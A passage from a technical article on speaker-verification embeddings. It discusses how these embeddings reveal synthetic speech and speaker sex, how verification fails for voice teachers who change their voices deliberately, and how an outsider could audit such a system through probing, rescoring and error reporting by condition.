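Speaker identity can't explain these results, because all the clips come from or imitate the same woman. Room noise and microphone differences could help distinguish the two commercial services' clips from her recordings, since the services' output doesn't come from her room. The WaveFake result is better evidence that the embeddings encode synthesis itself, because its clips are her own recordings, which seven programs converted to spectrograms and back into sound, so they should keep much of the original room's sound.

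The test with many speakers is less convincing, although its EER was also 0.0%. Each synthetic clip used one of 11 voices, and the researchers describe a random split but don't mention using different voices for training and testing. The classifier could have learned to recognise the 11 voices.

Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speaker and Spoof Embeddings via Probing*, found traces of synthesis in ECAPA-TDNN embeddings as well. They compared these embeddings with those of AASIST, a network trained to detect fake speech, on recordings that included 13 kinds of attack. Probes could recover the kind of attack, the speaker's sex and average pitch from either network's embeddings. The speaker's identity was much harder to recover from those of AASIST, whose task doesn't require it.

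AASIST's embeddings contain the speaker's sex, yet its scores for detecting fake speech had nearly the same distribution for men and women. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information to correct for differences between men's and women's voices, though it could also be that the network doesn't use it at all.

A bank that already computes TitaNet embeddings could add a clone detector with little extra computation. Ordinary verification can miss a good clone, because the clone's embedding is close to the real speaker's by design. But the detector described above was trained on speech from 2023 synthesisers, and it became less accurate when it had to cover several sources at once. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect speech from a synthesiser released this year.

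### People who change their voice

Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024), in *Speech After Gender*, recorded three trans-feminine voice teachers who can change their voices deliberately. Each read six sentences in up to 27 voices, combining low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance and weight (roughly, how buzzy or rumbling a voice sounds). The researchers tested two versions of ECAPA-TDNN on the recordings, one from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit and one from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain.

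Classifiers trained on each network's embeddings had identified the sex of ordinary speakers with 99.1% and 97.0% accuracy. For the three teachers, their outputs covered almost the whole range from female to male. With low pitch and resonance, the average probability of "male" was 0.61 for both networks. With high pitch and resonance, it fell to 0.32 for NeMo and 0.25 for SpeechBrain. The "sex" detected from an embedding therefore depends largely on how the voice sounds. A classifier that is right for 99% of speakers can still be wrong most of the time for particular people, which its average accuracy won't show.

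The networks were also worse at verification, with an equal error rate of 21.5% for NeMo and 29.0% for SpeechBrain, compared with less than 1% for both on VoxCeleb1. The more two voices of one teacher differed, the more often the networks classified them as different people.

Listeners also struggled. Six people recruited online were right 59% of the time, and the teachers, judging each other's recordings, were right 63% of the time. The networks scored about 78%, but this comparison overstates their advantage. The listeners heard a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%, while the networks judged all possible pairs. About two thirds of those pairs come from different teachers, so always answering "different" would score about 67%.

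These figures come from only three speakers, all trying to cover as wide a range as possible, so they can't predict how often a bank would reject its transgender customers. But they show that someone who retrains their voice after enrolment may stop matching the stored template. Letting customers enrol again without first passing a voice check would solve most of that problem.

### An audit that an outsider could run

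An auditor of a speaker-embedding network needs to know both what the embeddings reveal and whether it changes decisions. Each step of the audit answers only part of that:

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the properties | What to test | That the list is complete | A description of the training data |
| Build test sets | Which alternative explanations the later steps can exclude | How common each condition is in real use | Labelled recordings, with consent |
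| Probe with controls | That the embedding reveals a property | That decisions depend on it | Embeddings of the auditor's recordings |
| Search without labels | That a property missing from the list is there | That nothing else is | Many embeddings and the audio behind them |
| Change one thing and rescore | That the change affects scores | How often it happens in practice | Similarity scores |
| Report errors by condition | Who is affected, and how much | The cause | Decisions, and labelled live calls from the operator |

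The best way to start an audit is to list the properties that differ among the training speakers. The auditor should add whatever else will occur in use, such as hold music, phone codecs and cloned voices. Each property must also vary in the test recordings. Liu and colleagues could not predict the level of background noise from either embedding, but their recordings came from a very quiet room, so the noise level hardly varied.

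**Building the test sets.** The auditor needs recordings of new speakers for the probes. For the rescoring step, the auditor also needs recordings of the same people under different conditions, such as bilingual speakers in both languages or one clip recorded through several microphones. Some of these recordings are already public, including those in TidyVoice and VOiCES.

The number of speakers matters more than the number of clips. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of one group and 5% of another, an auditor needs about 580 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten clips from each of 58 people would not be enough, because a system that wrongly rejects one of a person's clips is more likely to reject that person's others.

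**Probing.** The controls for memorised speakers, confounded recordings and uneven classes all apply here.

An auditor can run a linear probe even if the supplier keeps the embeddings secret and returns only cosine scores. Suppose the auditor enrols 192 reference voices whose embeddings, scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{R}$. A new recording with embedding $\mathbf{e}$, also of length 1, then gets the scores

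$$\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{R}\mathbf{e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}=(\mathbf{R}^{-\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{s}$$

as long as no reference embedding is a weighted sum of the others. Any linear probe on the embedding therefore has an equivalent on the 192 scores, and the auditor can train it without knowing $\mathbf{R}$. Rounded scores would make this less accurate, and a system that returns only "accept" or "reject" would make it much harder. The same algebra means that a supplier who publishes exact scores is giving away much of what the embeddings contain.

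**Searching without labels.** An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate properties that nobody listed, such as Pluth and colleagues' split between Spanish-speaking men and women. *Sparse deepfake detection promotes better disentanglement* (Tahon, Tessier and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to AASIST and found that the sparse representation encoded some kinds of attack directly. The auditor should use recordings that they can listen to, and test every candidate on new ones. A simpler search, without an autoencoder, is to sort the verification errors by how far each score was from the threshold, listen to the worst few hundred and note what they have in common.

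An auditor can test whether a model's decisions depend on a feature by changing only that feature and rescoring the recordings. To test background music, the auditor would mix it into one recording of each pair, keep the threshold fixed and count how many decisions change. Repeating the test with noise at the same volume would show whether the effect is specific to music. Some alterations change more than one feature. Liu and colleagues changed the speed of recordings to see whether AASIST depends on speaking rate, but this also changes the pitch, so the extra errors could have come from either. If the embeddings are available, the auditor can also steer a feature and check whether the speaker still matches, which Pluth and colleagues did not do.

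An audit should report false acceptances and false rejections separately for each condition, at the threshold the system uses, rather than an equal error rate (EER) for each group. A single overall rate can hide a problem that affects only some customers. If a bank wrongly rejects 0.5% of customers who always speak one language and 10% of those who switch between languages, and 5% of its customers switch, its overall false-rejection rate is still just under 1%.

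An outsider can do most of this for TitaNet because its weights are public. To measure performance on a particular company's calls, though, the outsider needs labelled recordings from that company. Before anyone interprets the error rate, the auditor should check those recordings by comparing a file with itself, looking at the average score between strangers, and counting what the "impostor" recordings contain. On Gautam's live data, the average score and the count would have given people reason to question the 51% before they blamed the telephone line.
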